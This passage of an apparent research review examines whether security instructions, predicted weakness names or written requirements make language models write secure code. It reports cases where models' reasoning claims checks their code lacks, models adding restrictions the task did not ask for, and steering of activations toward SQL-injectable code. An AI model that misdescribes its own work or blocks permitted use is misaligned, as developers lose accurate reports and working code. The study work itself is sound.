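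The share of security steps rose no more for security-relevant requirements (9.8 percentage points) than for others (11.2 points). Mahmud and colleagues classed a requirement as security-relevant if its text contained at least two terms from a list that included "password", "encrypt" and "session". The list is coarse, since it also includes "file" and "key", and the true difference could be moderate in either direction. But there is no sign that the instruction made the models read the requirements more closely. The reasoning also became less specific, as the share of steps that referred to a concrete piece of code, such as a function name, fell from 46.5% to 38.2%.

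Steps about passwords, tokens and permissions were a partial exception. They rose from 13.3% to 16.6% for security-relevant requirements but didn't rise for the others. The secure prompt doesn't mention these subjects, so the models must have taken them from the requirement. The effect is small and only just statistically significant.

### Checks that appear only in the reasoning

The code changed too. Mahmud and colleagues searched each function for a recognisable check, such as a test for an empty value, a comparison of sizes or a statement that raises an error. Leaving out functions with no real body, the share with a check rose from 23% to 39%. Their counts also show how often the reasoning and the code matched:

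| Per 100 functions | Plain prompt | Secure prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a check, code has one | 16 | 34 |
| Reasoning mentions a check, code has none | 32 | 34 |
| Reasoning mentions no check, code has one | 7 | 5 |
| Neither | 45 | 27 |

With the secure prompt, twice as many functions had both a check and reasoning that mentioned one. But with either prompt, in about a third of all functions, the reasoning mentioned a check and the code had none. In one of these, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B had to validate a website's HTML. Its reasoning covered parsing the page and scanning it for harmful content, and named libraries that could do this. The function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page.

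The search can miss mismatches because it accepts any check in the code, even if the reasoning described a different one. It can also report false mismatches because it treats the word "ensure" as a mention of a check, although a phrase like "ensure that the total is correct" may not refer to one. Nobody verified this measure by hand.

Two annotators checked the measure of security reasoning on 150 steps, without knowing which prompt had produced each step. They rejected many matches on general words such as "ensure" and "robust", so the researchers removed those words and recalculated the results. The annotators agreed with 79% and 89% of the steps that the revised lists flagged, but the lists missed more than half of the steps that the annotators had marked. In this sample, security reasoning rose by 27 and 24 points according to the annotators and by 9 points according to the automatic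 measure, so the true change may be larger than the headline figure.

These results may not carry over to large models, because the small ones struggled with the task. With either prompt, more than a quarter of their functions were stubs, with an empty body or a placeholder instead of logic. No model's code compiled for more than 22% of the sections. A model that can't finish a function probably can't finish its checks either, so some of the missing checks look like capability failures. The reasoning that the researchers analysed was also a short explanation that the models were prompted to give, whereas larger reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

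### Mentioning security and naming the right weakness

Wang, Mündler and colleagues tested four of those larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how often the reasoning contained any security word and how often it contained a word for the weakness the task tested. They used a silent prompt, a generic reminder, and a structured prompt that told the model to list the catalogue entries that might apply, draft the code and then revise it. They also trained the models on about 1,300 examples of such reasoning, written by a stronger model, then tested them with the silent prompt.

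The averages below are for CWEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks that runs tests for both function and security.

| Average of four models | Reasoning mentions security | Reasoning mentions the tested weakness | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 46.3% | 15.7% | 58.9% |
| Generic reminder | 63.9% | 20.3% | 64.8% |
| Structured prompt | 97.5% | 35.2% | 72.9% |
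| Silent prompt after training | 99.8% | 48.2% | 82.0% |

The generic reminder raised mentions of security by nearly 18 points, but mentions of the right weakness by less than 5. As with the greeting page, much of the additional security reasoning seems to have been about something else. Keyword counts are crude because they can miss a weakness described in other words. Still, the code became more secure as mentions of the right weakness increased.

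The training seems to have taught a general habit as well as particular fixes. After training only on examples of injection vulnerabilities, QwQ 32B also wrote secure code more often on memory-safety tasks.

In larger models too, identifying a risk in the reasoning doesn't guarantee that the code will protect against it. In one run described in *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix supplied by the user. In its reasoning, the model identified prefixes containing "#" or "?" as invalid, but its code rejected only empty prefixes and those containing slashes. An attacker could therefore enter "evil.com#" and redirect the request to another site.

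Han and colleagues searched the reasoning of six open models for the words "secure" and "vulnerable" and their variants. The link between these mentions and the security of the code varied greatly. On CWEval, about 5% of GLM-5.3-Flash's working programs were insecure when its reasoning mentioned security, compared with about 19% when it didn't. On a harder benchmark, 61% of MiniMax-M3's working programs were insecure whether or not its reasoning mentioned security. These are correlations, and a model may mention security more often on some kinds of task than on others.

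### Grammar and position

The rest of the request may affect security too. *The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) started with 150 programming requests that contain no security instruction. The researchers used a parser to divide each sentence into grammatical phrases, then removed one phrase at a time to make new versions of the request. This produced 4,320 edited requests each for C, Java and Python. Three open models with 14.7 to 72 billion parameters (Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Athene-V2) answered all of them, and CodeQL searched the programs for vulnerabilities.

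The effect of removing a phrase depended on which sentence it came from. In Python, CodeQL flagged programs 1.25 to 1.30 times as often after removals from the second sentence as after removals elsewhere, and up to 2.24 times as often after removals from later sentences. In Java, it flagged programs 1.61 to 2.31 times as often after removals from the first sentence as after other removals. The type of phrase also mattered in Python. Removing a question word such as "how" was associated with 1.73 to 1.88 times the risk, and removing a verb phrase with a 12% to 15% higher risk in two of the models. CodeQL flagged fewer than 1% of the C programs, too few to compare.

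Cicalese and colleagues conclude that people who shorten a prompt may accidentally remove words that keep the code secure. That is plausible, but their study doesn't establish it, because they compared each kind of edit with all the other edits and not with the same request before the edit. CodeQL flagged all of Qwen's Python programs after an edit to the sixth sentence, but only long requests have a sixth sentence, and those may describe applications that come out vulnerable however they are worded. The percentages for question words also appear to come from only 27 edits.

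The effect looks smaller in the overall rates. According to the paper's table, CodeQL flagged 37% to 41% of the Python programs from the original requests and 39% to 45% of those from the edited ones, though the paper's text reports the opposite direction. The comparison is also imperfect because longer requests produce more edited versions and so count for more. The study didn't test whether the programs worked. It gives some reason to be careful when cutting a prompt, but little evidence that a particular part of speech protects the code.

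### From one phrase to worked examples

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consulting firm IOActive, tested whether a more detailed security instruction helps more than a single word. In the main part of the study, Flood gave 27 AI systems 730 requests that didn't mention security. He then tried five levels of security instruction on nine of the models. Automated detectors gave each program 0, 1 or 2 points, and a model's score is its percentage of the possible points.

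The two models from Anthropic responded differently from the other seven, which came from OpenAI or were open models:

| Instruction | Average score, two Claude models | Average score, seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| "Write secure code" | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| Brief mention of the type of threat | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| Detailed security principles | 60.6% | 55.7% |
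| Examples of secure and insecure code | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Request to review and fix its own answer | 61.7% | 55.7% |

The instruction "Write secure code" raised the scores of both Claude models, giving them most of their total improvement, but lowered the scores of all seven other models. The average for those seven then rose with each more detailed instruction up to the code examples, but these gains mostly made up for the initial drop.

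However, the scores are weak evidence about security, because the detectors rely on static analysis and the scores don't depend on whether the program works. With no security instruction, CodeLlama scored 60.3%, higher than the 55.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer and stronger model. One possible reason is that short or incomplete programs give the detectors less to flag. This could also explain why asking for security lowered some scores, if it led models to write longer programs.

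Chance also affects the scores. When Flood had 20 models repeat a set of requests five times at a setting that makes answers more random, the gap between a model's best and worst run averaged 6.65 points. Most of the changes between instructions are smaller than that, though chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in all seven models. IOActive also has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs expert review. The report gives the average score of the 27 systems as 58.9% in one place and 59.8% in another.

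*Broken by Default* (2026) likewise found little benefit from a general instruction. Across five models and 50 requests, a prompt that asked for security best practices and protection against integer overflow reduced the average vulnerability rate from 64.8% to 60.8%, or two fewer vulnerable programs per model. Authentication and cryptography improved slightly, while the rate of memory allocation flaws hardly changed.

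### A style of code or a question about the program

Some newer coding agents respond much more strongly. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) had agents rewrite parts of real projects that once contained a vulnerability. The agents first worked from 450 task descriptions that never mention security, then from the same descriptions with an added sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

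| Correct-and-secure rate | Silent prompt | With the extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of working programs changed by at most about three points for any model. The sentence therefore seems to have prompted the first three models to add protections they could already write, which means many of their earlier failures were specification failures.

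The improvement varied with the kind of weakness. With the extra sentence, these three models wrote correct and secure code for about half of the tasks that involved memory safety, file paths or loading stored objects. They still failed nearly all of the tasks in which the program had to withhold certain data or refuse to contact certain addresses. Careful programmers check array bounds in almost any C program, but which data a page may reveal depends on who uses the page. The benchmark has only 15 scenarios of the second kind, and even a careful reader might not have been able to work out the rule in some of them.

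A security instruction can also lead a model to add protections that a program doesn't need. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* compared web applications that Claude Code and Codex built with and without a fixed paragraph of security requirements. Among the Node.js applications that had no users, accounts or sessions, 95% included a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 45% when it didn't.

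The agents were partly following instructions, because the paragraph was marked as mandatory and explicitly required password hashing and secure session cookies. But an agent that had considered what this program needed could have left out password hashing where there were no passwords. The additions also increased high-severity warnings about the packages the applications relied on from 198 to 344, although such warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

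On this evidence, "secure" mainly prompts models to add familiar protections. Capable models choose these with some regard for the program, since adding checks at random would be very unlikely to produce GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. It's much less clear that the word makes a model work out threats specific to the program. BaxBench's generic reminder gave Claude Opus 4.5 most of the benefit it got from having the weaknesses named, but web backends tend to face well-known attacks, which familiar protections largely address. The most direct test is Mahmud and colleagues' comparison of security-relevant requirements with other requirements, but it covers only models that often couldn't finish the code. Repeating it on a current model would be more informative, especially with random weakness names as a control.

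## Naming the likely weakness for the model

If the word "secure" mainly leads models to add familiar protections, naming the weakness relevant to the task should help more. BaxBench's oracle reminder does this, but only because the prompt's writer had seen the tests. Several research teams instead have a language model predict the weakness from the task description. Their premise is that models have security knowledge but don't apply it until something points out the relevant risk. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* calls this "knowledge dormancy".

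If a model already knows the defence, naming a weakness should help nearly as much as explaining it in full, and naming an irrelevant one should help very little. The model should also be able to find the flaw in its own code afterwards. If the name alone didn't help, or if the model kept writing the flaw that the prompt named, the problem would look more like a capability failure. In an intermediate case, a model can write the defence but can't tell which tasks need it.

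### Two models and a catalogue

The paper's method, BRACE, divides the work between two models:

1. The first model, the selector, reads only the programming task. It lists a few weaknesses that could plausibly arise during implementation, with their catalogue numbers. It doesn't see the tests, a reference solution or any generated code.
2. An ordinary program looks up each number in a copy of the CWE catalogue. It drops duplicates and numbers that don't exist, and replaces the selector's explanations with the catalogue's own descriptions and advice.
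3. The program adds these notes to the original request, along with an instruction to avoid the listed weaknesses and keep the required behaviour.
4. The second model writes the code.

The person asking needs no security knowledge, and neither the model that predicts the weaknesses nor the one that writes the code needs retraining. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, made the predictions, and every coding model received the same ones. On C++ and Java tasks, results were best with lists of three to five weaknesses. With 100, the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%, so pasting in a large part of the catalogue works less well than choosing a few likely weaknesses.

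### Right names, random names and self-review

The main tests use CyberNative, a synthetic dataset that pairs each programming question with a safe and an unsafe answer. Four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 142 questions in each of C++, Java and Python.

| What the model received | Programs judged safe |
|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and advice | 44.2% |
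| Its own audit of its first draft | 54.9% |
| Three predicted weaknesses, names and numbers only | 88.0% |
| BRACE's full notes | 91.2% |

The random weaknesses came from the same catalogue in the same format, so extra security text by itself explains only about 10 of the 57 points BRACE gained over the generic reminder. The names alone worked nearly as well as the full notes, and even a single name brought the average to 83.0%. These models could evidently write most of the defences without instructions. A stricter control would have used wrong weaknesses that sound plausible for the task, since a model can probably ignore an unrelated one.

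In the self-review condition, each model wrote a draft, noted what was wrong with it, and repaired it in a fresh conversation using those notes. This raised the average from 17.8% for the drafts to 54.9%, well short of BRACE. One likely reason is that small models are poor at spotting the relevant weakness. On CWEval's 119 tasks, Gemma 4 31B ranked the exact weakness first 45.4% of the time and in its top three 58.0% of the time. The four smaller models ranked it in their top three only 9% to 33% of the time.

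The results for these models fit the intermediate case better than the claim of dormant knowledge. The models could write the defence, but they needed a model more than twice their size to specify which one.

By contrast, six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got most of their gain from a generic reminder, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on BaxBench. On average, 21.8% of the six models' programs were judged safe with no reminder, 84.3% with the generic reminder and 95.4% with BRACE. These models therefore seldom needed the prompt to name the weakness.

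### What counts as safe on CyberNative

These figures are weaker evidence than executed tests because no one ran the programs. A small language model, fine-tuned to sort code into safe and unsafe, classified each program from up to 512 of its tokens. Its classifications matched 95.5% of CyberNative's own labels, but only 83.8% of the labels that the researchers gave by hand to 142 generated Python programs.

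The dataset's labels may be part of the problem. Three much larger general models matched them only 57.5% to 63.1% of the time, mainly because they classified most of the answers labeled safe as vulnerable. GPT-5.5 did so for 305 of 400. The large models may flag too many answers, or many of the answers labeled safe may still contain flaws. If those answers do contain flaws, the small classifier has partly learned what answers labeled safe in this dataset look like.

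Some of the questions ask for something dangerous, rather than just leaving security unmentioned. One requests a C++ program that puts "This is a long string" into a 20-character array, copies it into a 10-character array with `strcpy`, and prints the result. `strcpy` doesn't check whether the text fits. The text has 21 characters, which is too long even for the first array, and standard C++ doesn't allow a program to put it there. The code written with BRACE shortens the text, copies only the first nine characters, and prints "This is a".

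That version is safe, but it isn't what the user asked for. The researchers included such questions deliberately, arguing that an assistant should replace a dangerous call even when the user names it. A low score with the silent prompt therefore partly measures obedience, which makes it a weaker measure of whether a model can infer an unstated requirement.

### When the tests run the code

On CWEval, six open models made ten attempts at each task. A task counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the functional and the security tests, which is more lenient than scoring a single attempt. The average share of tasks solved rose from 49.7% with a prompt that didn't mention security to 61.9% with a generic reminder and 69.6% with BRACE, so more than half of the improvement didn't require naming a weakness.

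One of the six models, Gemma 4 31B, was also the selector. Because no larger model supplied the diagnosis, this case is a better test of whether a model has knowledge it doesn't use. Gemma solved 60.5% of the tasks with the silent prompt, 79.0% with the reminder and 82.4% with BRACE, which is four more tasks than with the reminder.

The researchers also ran BaxBench with Gemma 4 31B in both roles. Their percentages correspond to these counts for the 308 tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go:

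| Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench | Working | Working and secure | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 203 | 104 | 51% |
| Generic reminder | 199 | 115 | 58% |
| BRACE | 191 | 130 | 68% |

BRACE produced 15 more correct and secure programs than the reminder did, but 12 of those 15 were in Go. The benefit is useful, though far smaller than CyberNative suggests. On SusVibes, which uses existing projects, even naming the tested weakness brought no overall gain on the original tests.

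A task description shares few words with the weakness catalogue because it describes what a program should do, not what can go wrong. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) improve predictions by having a model first write a hypothetical vulnerable solution, then using that text to search the catalogue. On CWEval, the right weakness appeared among the top five results 89.1% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a search with the task description alone.

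A model that is told the right weakness can still write the wrong defence. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's examples, a function stores user-supplied values for the headers of a web response, and a line break in a value would let an attacker add headers. Given only the task, Qwen3-Coder-30B did not check for line breaks. With catalogue notes in the prompt, it blocked them, but four of its five attempts failed because they also rejected ordinary language preferences such as "en-US, en;q=0.9". Their full method adds generated tests and repairs to catch such mistakes, and with it Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote correct and secure code 92.1% of the time.

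*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) adds a second agent that checks the predictions before the coding model sees them. On the CodeGuard+ benchmark, this raised Gemma 4 31B's correct-and-secure rate from 64.7% to 77.5%. The prompts also contained examples of real fixes, so the gain doesn't come only from knowledge the model already had. The paper shares an author with BRACE, so it isn't fully independent support.

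### Finding the flaw afterwards

If a model knows about a flaw but doesn't use that knowledge when writing code, it should recognise the flaw when it reviews the code. In *Broken by Default*, by the founders of a security company, five models reviewed 89 of their own programs with mathematically proven flaws and identified 70 as vulnerable. But the models reviewed no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. GPT-5.5's verdicts on the CyberNative answers suggest that this is a serious concern.

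Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, use a comparison that avoids this problem. A model reads a finished program twice, once with an instruction to review it for security and once to review it for style. In each case the researchers measure how probable the model finds each token of the existing program as part of its revised version. For token t, the score is

d(t) = log p_style(t) − log p_security(t)

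A high score means a security reviewer would have written something else at that point. In a calculator program built on `eval`, the actual text after `eval` had a probability of 51% in the style review and less than 1% in the security review, where the reviewer expected code that would parse the input safely.

When a model had written both secure and insecure working programs for a task, it used its own security review to choose a secure one 67.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B reached 76%, while the 1.5B version did no better than chance. So capable models have some security knowledge that they didn't use while writing the programs, but their reviews are far from reliable.

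Models can often repair a flaw when something outside the model finds it. Han and colleagues built a monitor that scans draft code inside a model's reasoning and inserts a warning as soon as a security rule matches. On tasks that two models had failed on security, the share of answers that were both correct and secure rose from below 15% to between 72.8% and 98.1%. They had calibrated the rules to the corpus, so the warning is something like an oracle reminder given partway through the model's reasoning.

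### Testing knowledge and code separately

Most of these experiments measure a model's knowledge indirectly, through the code it writes or chooses. The survey *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures it directly with a new framework called KAUGE. The framework tests the model's knowledge of secure coding principles and checks whether its code works, survives an attack, and follows the principles that should stop that attack.

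For the knowledge test, a language model turned 456 published rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. One question describes an endpoint that returns another user's profile without a permission check, and asks whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check. The four main models' average scores ranged from 86.2% to 96.5%, depending on the model and the source of the rules. On CWEval, their correct-and-secure rates averaged 47.9 points below their knowledge scores, and on BaxBench the average gap was 72.9 points.

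These gaps overstate how much knowledge goes unused. Choosing between two answers is much easier than writing a program, and the code score also counts failures that have nothing to do with security. Qwen2.5-14B scored 90.6% on the questions but produced a working BaxBench application for only 12.8% of tasks, so the gap would have been nearly 78 points even if every working application had been secure.

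Models that scored better on the questions also tended to write more correct and secure code. Across ten models, the rank correlation was 0.71 on CWEval and 0.63 on BaxBench, though the second wasn't statistically significant. Three of the ten are versions of the same Qwen model, and stronger models tend to do better on almost any test, so these correlations don't show that knowing the principles caused the better code.

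The results for a single model under different conditions are more informative, because its knowledge stays the same:

| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on CWEval | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent prompt | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71% |
| Generic reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 88% |
| Criticise and improve its own answer | 59.7% | 57.1% | 96% |
| Working as a coding agent | 96.6% | 91.6% | 95% |

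When the model criticized and revised its own code, nearly all the code that still worked was secure, but the revisions broke much of the rest. In one task, the model replaced the requested type of encryption with a safer one, and the test could no longer decrypt the result. When the model ran as an agent with access to files and a command line, more of its code worked and more of it was secure. Some of its earlier failures therefore came from the conditions it worked under.

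### Code that follows the principle and still fails

For the third layer, language models listed the combinations of principles that should stop each attack, then judged whether the working code followed any of those combinations. The code withstood the attack without following a listed combination in 1,100 cases, and it followed one but the attack still succeeded in 287. These counts are approximate, since the models' judgments matched human labels about 82% of the time.

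Code of the first kind often contains a defence missing from the list. In one task, an agent prevented path traversal with a sound check that the final path lay inside the permitted folder. The second kind shows how little a principle can specify. In a task involving response headers, a Qwen model fine-tuned for security validated the user's value, as the principle requires, but it checked only that the value could be encoded as UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and line breaks pass that check.

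This may explain why naming principles in the prompt helped so little. When Patir and colleagues gave the models the principles relevant to each task, the share of correct programs that were also secure was 12.4 percentage points higher than with the silent prompt. But the share of all programs that were both correct and secure was 1.1 points lower, because fewer programs worked. In the hardware designs, by contrast, a model's own analysis more than doubled the share that were both correct and secure.

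### A prediction made on request

BRACE gives good evidence that a short, relevant hint changes which protections a model adds, but much weaker evidence about the implicit threat model behind the original code. In most experiments, one model predicted the likely weakness and another wrote the code. Even when Gemma 4 31B did both, the selector was asked which weaknesses could plausibly arise, and a model can answer that without having considered those weaknesses while coding.

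Suppose a model writes the calculator with `eval` and later, when asked, lists code injection as a risk. It may have assumed that only trusted people would use the program, or it may have assumed nothing and copied the usual solution. The list of risks would be the same in both cases. A stated risk also doesn't reliably predict the code, since the agents in SusVibes often named the right weakness and then wrote code that contained it.

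The name of a weakness is also only part of a threat model. "Missing authorisation" doesn't specify whether the program should keep out strangers or staff from another ward. None of these studies changed such details in the task to see whether the predicted risks and the protections in the code changed together. If they did, that would be better evidence that both came from the same assumption.

Models' repeated answers to the same task suggest that they have stable defaults. Rahman and colleagues found that for 86% of insecure working programs, the same model's other answers to the task were all insecure too. The task explained 57% of the variation in whether working code was insecure, while the model explained only 6%. This may be because different models interpret a task similarly, or because they learned the same habits from similar code.

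In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations as it chose between secure and insecure code, and averaged the difference to get a direction that represents security. In their example, the tokens of an outdated password hash pointed away from that direction. Adding the direction to the activations while the model wrote a database query produced a safe query, and subtracting it produced one open to SQL injection.

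The researchers conclude that models are often "aware" of a flaw as they write it, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A model could associate the name of an old hash function with insecurity without judging whether this program needs a better one. The models were also fairly old and small (7 to 16 billion parameters). The signal has the advantage of appearing while the model writes, unlike a prediction made on request, but it distinguishes secure from insecure code without showing which attacker, if any, the model had assumed.

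## Giving the agent written security requirements

Naming a weakness doesn't specify whom the program should keep out or how strict its checks should be. Many organisations have already written down such decisions in a standard, policy or manual, which a coding agent can read before it starts. This approach doesn't require someone who knows the tests, as an oracle reminder does, or a second model to guess the likely weaknesses, as BRACE does. Farinha tried it on the benchmarks BaxBench and DualGauge.

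### Tests that define the attack

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes 307 programming tasks in ordinary language. The model is given no existing code and no information about where the program will run. Each task has about six functional and six security tests, and a program counts as correct and secure only if it passes all of them.

Because the task gives no deployment context, each security test defines its own threat model, which consists of one attack and the effect that the attack must not have. Any defence that prevents the effect is acceptable. One test asks a program for the file "../../etc/passwd", which lies outside the permitted folder. One model's program passed by refusing the request, and another passed by working out where the path led and checking that it was inside the folder. A third program failed because it joined the visitor's path to the folder's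 name. Python drops the folder's name when the second path is absolute, so the program listed a system directory when given such a path.

Output alone often can't show whether a program violated a requirement, since a program that opens a forbidden file and then fails to read it may return the same empty result as one that never opened it. A language model therefore examines the code and a record of the lines that ran. When checked against 307 hand-labelled verdicts, the model made 36 mistakes, and was too strict slightly more often than too lenient.

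Judging the effect of an attack avoids a problem in SusVibes, where some tests were tied to the original developers' fix. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to features in real projects. A program can block unauthorised access by redirecting the visitor or returning an error, and either is acceptable. AuraForge's tests wrongly failed sound code 83% less often than tests written by people.

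Patir and colleagues argue that their verdicts don't depend on a use case, because no deployment should let these attacks succeed. That is convincing when the task names the permitted folder. It's less convincing for a script whose only user could open any of those files anyway, since that user isn't attacking anything by typing a path outside the folder. The rule defines a successful defence, but someone still had to decide which attacks to include.

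The best of the ten main models on DualGauge, GPT-5, wrote correct and secure Python programs for only 14.8% of the tasks. The low scores are partly unrelated to security. In a sample of 15 functional failures, 14 programs got the output format wrong rather than the computation, and the task descriptions often don't specify the format. Passing the functional tests therefore depends partly on guessing the expected format.

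### From a manual to the agent

Farinha's requirements come from a versioned security manual in which every requirement has a permanent identifier. A selection program takes the text of the task and a risk level, which was medium for every task. It matches terms in the task to families of requirements and returns those that apply at that level. The program has no access to the tests, and its output contains no code.

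On 59 of DualGauge's Python tasks, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 called the selection program itself and then wrote the code. On BaxBench's 28 scenarios, a separate agent called the program, discarded requirements that didn't fit, and put the rest into the prompt where a security reminder would normally go. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered the prompt once, using the Python framework FastAPI.

| | Working | Correct and secure | Secure share among correct |
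|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge, silent prompt | 25 of 59 | 12 | 48% |
| DualGauge, written requirements | 20 of 59 | 18 | 90% |
| BaxBench, silent prompt | 26 of 28 | 17 | 65% |
| BaxBench, written requirements | 21 of 28 | 18 | 86% |
| BaxBench, oracle reminder | 27 of 28 | 23 | 85% |

Counting security alone, the share of DualGauge tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0% with the written requirements. Twenty-three tasks improved and three got worse, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The change was largest for log injection, the forging of log entries, which BaxBench's logger also has to prevent. The agent's programs passed none of the nine log injection tests without the requirements and all nine with them, so they had lacked this protection because it wasn't specified.

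On BaxBench, the secure share was about the same as with the oracle reminder, even though the selection program had no information about the tests. But the manual had gaps. In one scenario, none of the 41 requirements it supplied covered text patterns that take extremely long to match. The program written from those requirements failed the test for that weakness, as did the one written from the silent prompt. The program written with the oracle reminder, which named the weakness, passed.

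The correct-and-secure rate didn't improve significantly on either benchmark. On DualGauge, the number of tasks with correct and secure solutions rose from 12 to 18, which could be chance. On BaxBench it rose by one, and when Claude Code wrote the programs it fell by one in FastAPI and by two in Flask. With 28 scenarios, the study had only about a 14% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one published for the oracle reminder, so these results can't rule out a useful improvement.

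The DualGauge gain also depends on a repair to the benchmark's software. A fault had kept 22 of the 59 programs written with the security requirements from starting. Before Farinha fixed it and ran them again, 11 of the 59 counted as correct and secure, one fewer than with the prompt that left the requirements out. The language model that judged security also wrongly passed two programs on every security test, although neither had run.

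The study's design has other limits. Farinha wrote the manual, built the selection program and classified the failures, and no outside expert has reviewed the manual's content. Each task got one attempt per condition. Thirty-three of the 59 DualGauge tasks had already appeared in trial runs, while the instructions to the agent were still changing. The study also had no comparison condition with only a generic security reminder. On the full BaxBench, such a reminder alone brought Opus 4.5's secure share to 78%, so much of the benefit may have come from mentioning security.

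### Code that was stricter than the tests

In the single-answer run on BaxBench, adding the requirements led the model to fail six tasks that it had solved with the silent prompt. Two of the failures were ordinary bugs. One program rejected every valid expression, and another relied on a missing library. In the other four, the code was stricter than the task required. Farinha attributes these four to tests that depend on assumptions the task never stated, but the cases differ.

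One program required passwords of at least eight characters, the same minimum that an American government guideline sets, but the test tried to register a user with "pass1". The request didn't mention length, and the test's author probably just needed a password and had no opinion about short ones. For a service that strangers can join, the model seems to have guessed the developer's wishes better than the test's author did. The developer of a prototype might well type "pass1" too, but would see the error and pick something longer.

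Another program rejected the benchmark's 11-character application secret and did not start. Web applications commonly use such secrets to sign login tokens, and anyone who guesses the secret can forge a login. The standard that Farinha cites calls for at least 256 bits, and 11 ordinary characters provide at most 88. The model was right about the risk, but it's less clear that the developer wanted the program to stop. Short secrets are common on a developer's own machine, where a warning would have pointed out the problem without blocking work. The request didn't specify whether the program was for development or for a public launch, where the model's strict check would be appropriate.

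Strictness is hardest to justify for unknown fields. The specification for a login request listed an email address and a password. The test reused its registration data, which also contained a name, and the program rejected the request as a failed login. Rejecting unknown fields can stop a visitor from adding a field such as "admin: true", but ignoring them stops that too, and an extra name does no harm. A real app that sent the name would lock out its users with a misleading error. The model had followed its instructions, which called for "rejection of unknown fields", so the mistake came from advice that nobody had checked against this program. The fourth program rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.

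When Farinha rescored the Claude Code programs with the more realistic test values chosen afterwards, 20 FastAPI programs written with the security requirements were correct and secure, compared with 17 written from the prompt that didn't mention security. In Flask, the count was 19 for both prompts. Unrealistic test values therefore seem to explain much of the loss in functionality.

On DualGauge, 17 of the 23 tasks that gained full security failed at least one functional test. In seven of these tasks, Farinha traced the failure to code that enforced a protection the test didn't expect. A published standard supported the code in only one of the seven. In the other six, the protection was a defensible habit with no agreed threshold, and a reasonable developer could have wanted either behaviour.

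Sometimes the request makes clear what the developer wanted. Al Mamun and Uddin describe a function that should list the contents of any valid directory. Given a prompt tuned on examples of secure code, GPT-OSS-20B wrote a version that rejected every absolute path, including "/tmp/reports". Other attempts accepted only paths inside the current folder. All five attempts were secure, but only one worked. The task called for neither restriction, so here the model plainly misread the developer.

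Tests can also miss excessive strictness. One DualGauge task is to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number and handles conditions that could cause an endless loop. Given the requirements, Claude Code wrote a function that rejected any n above 100,000, a limit the model chose itself, and returned "Invalid input." The cap is sensible on a public website, because the uncapped version ran on a request for the 10<sup>15</sup>th number until the test stopped it after a minute. The cap would also block a mathematician who wants the 200,000th number, yet both versions passed all 12 tests.

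The BaxBench programs contained similar additions. Of the 28 written with the requirements, 16 limited visitors' request rate or usage, and 21 disabled the application's developer documentation pages. None of these choices affected the score. *MACGen (2026)*, which describes a system of agents for secure coding, concedes that the line between necessary security and overengineering is often unclear. It suggests grading the level of protection or varying the functional tests with the security assumptions. The password "pass1" could then be valid for a prototype but not for a bank.

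Written requirements make unwanted strictness easier to find. In 27 of the 28 programs, comments cited the requirements behind particular lines. In the login code, for instance, a comment on the line that rejected unknown fields gave the requirement's number. A developer who disagrees with the rule can see where it came from and delete it.

### General rules and rules for one application

A requirements document that describes the setting can be much shorter than a manual. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) put the same 267-word document before each of 50 backend tasks. The document describes a regulated finance and healthcare codebase and lists rules such as storing passwords only as slow, salted hashes. It also includes an instruction to read ambiguous requirements in the strictest way consistent with the task "without inventing scope".

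Across five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, automated checks found 23 defects, down from 148. The largest drop was in the handling of money, from 66 to 8. Defects in authentication and access, where the models already made fewer mistakes, fell from 19 to 8. The checks look for violations of the rules in the text, but Bandit, which has no connection to the text, also reported fewer serious problems (11, down from 53). Dhuri didn't test whether the programs worked, so the study can't show whether the strict reading broke anything.

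*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues, 2026) measured the limits of general security rules on a booking system for tennis courts. In the first condition, a coding agent with GPT-5.3-Codex built the system from a detailed functional specification. In the second, it also received the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard, a public list of general requirements. In the third, a security model of this particular system replaced the OWASP standard. The agent built each version three times, and the table gives the most common overall result and the breakdown by category.

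| Failed tests | Functional specification only | With the general standard | With the system's own security model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 221 tests | 50 | 42 | 36 |
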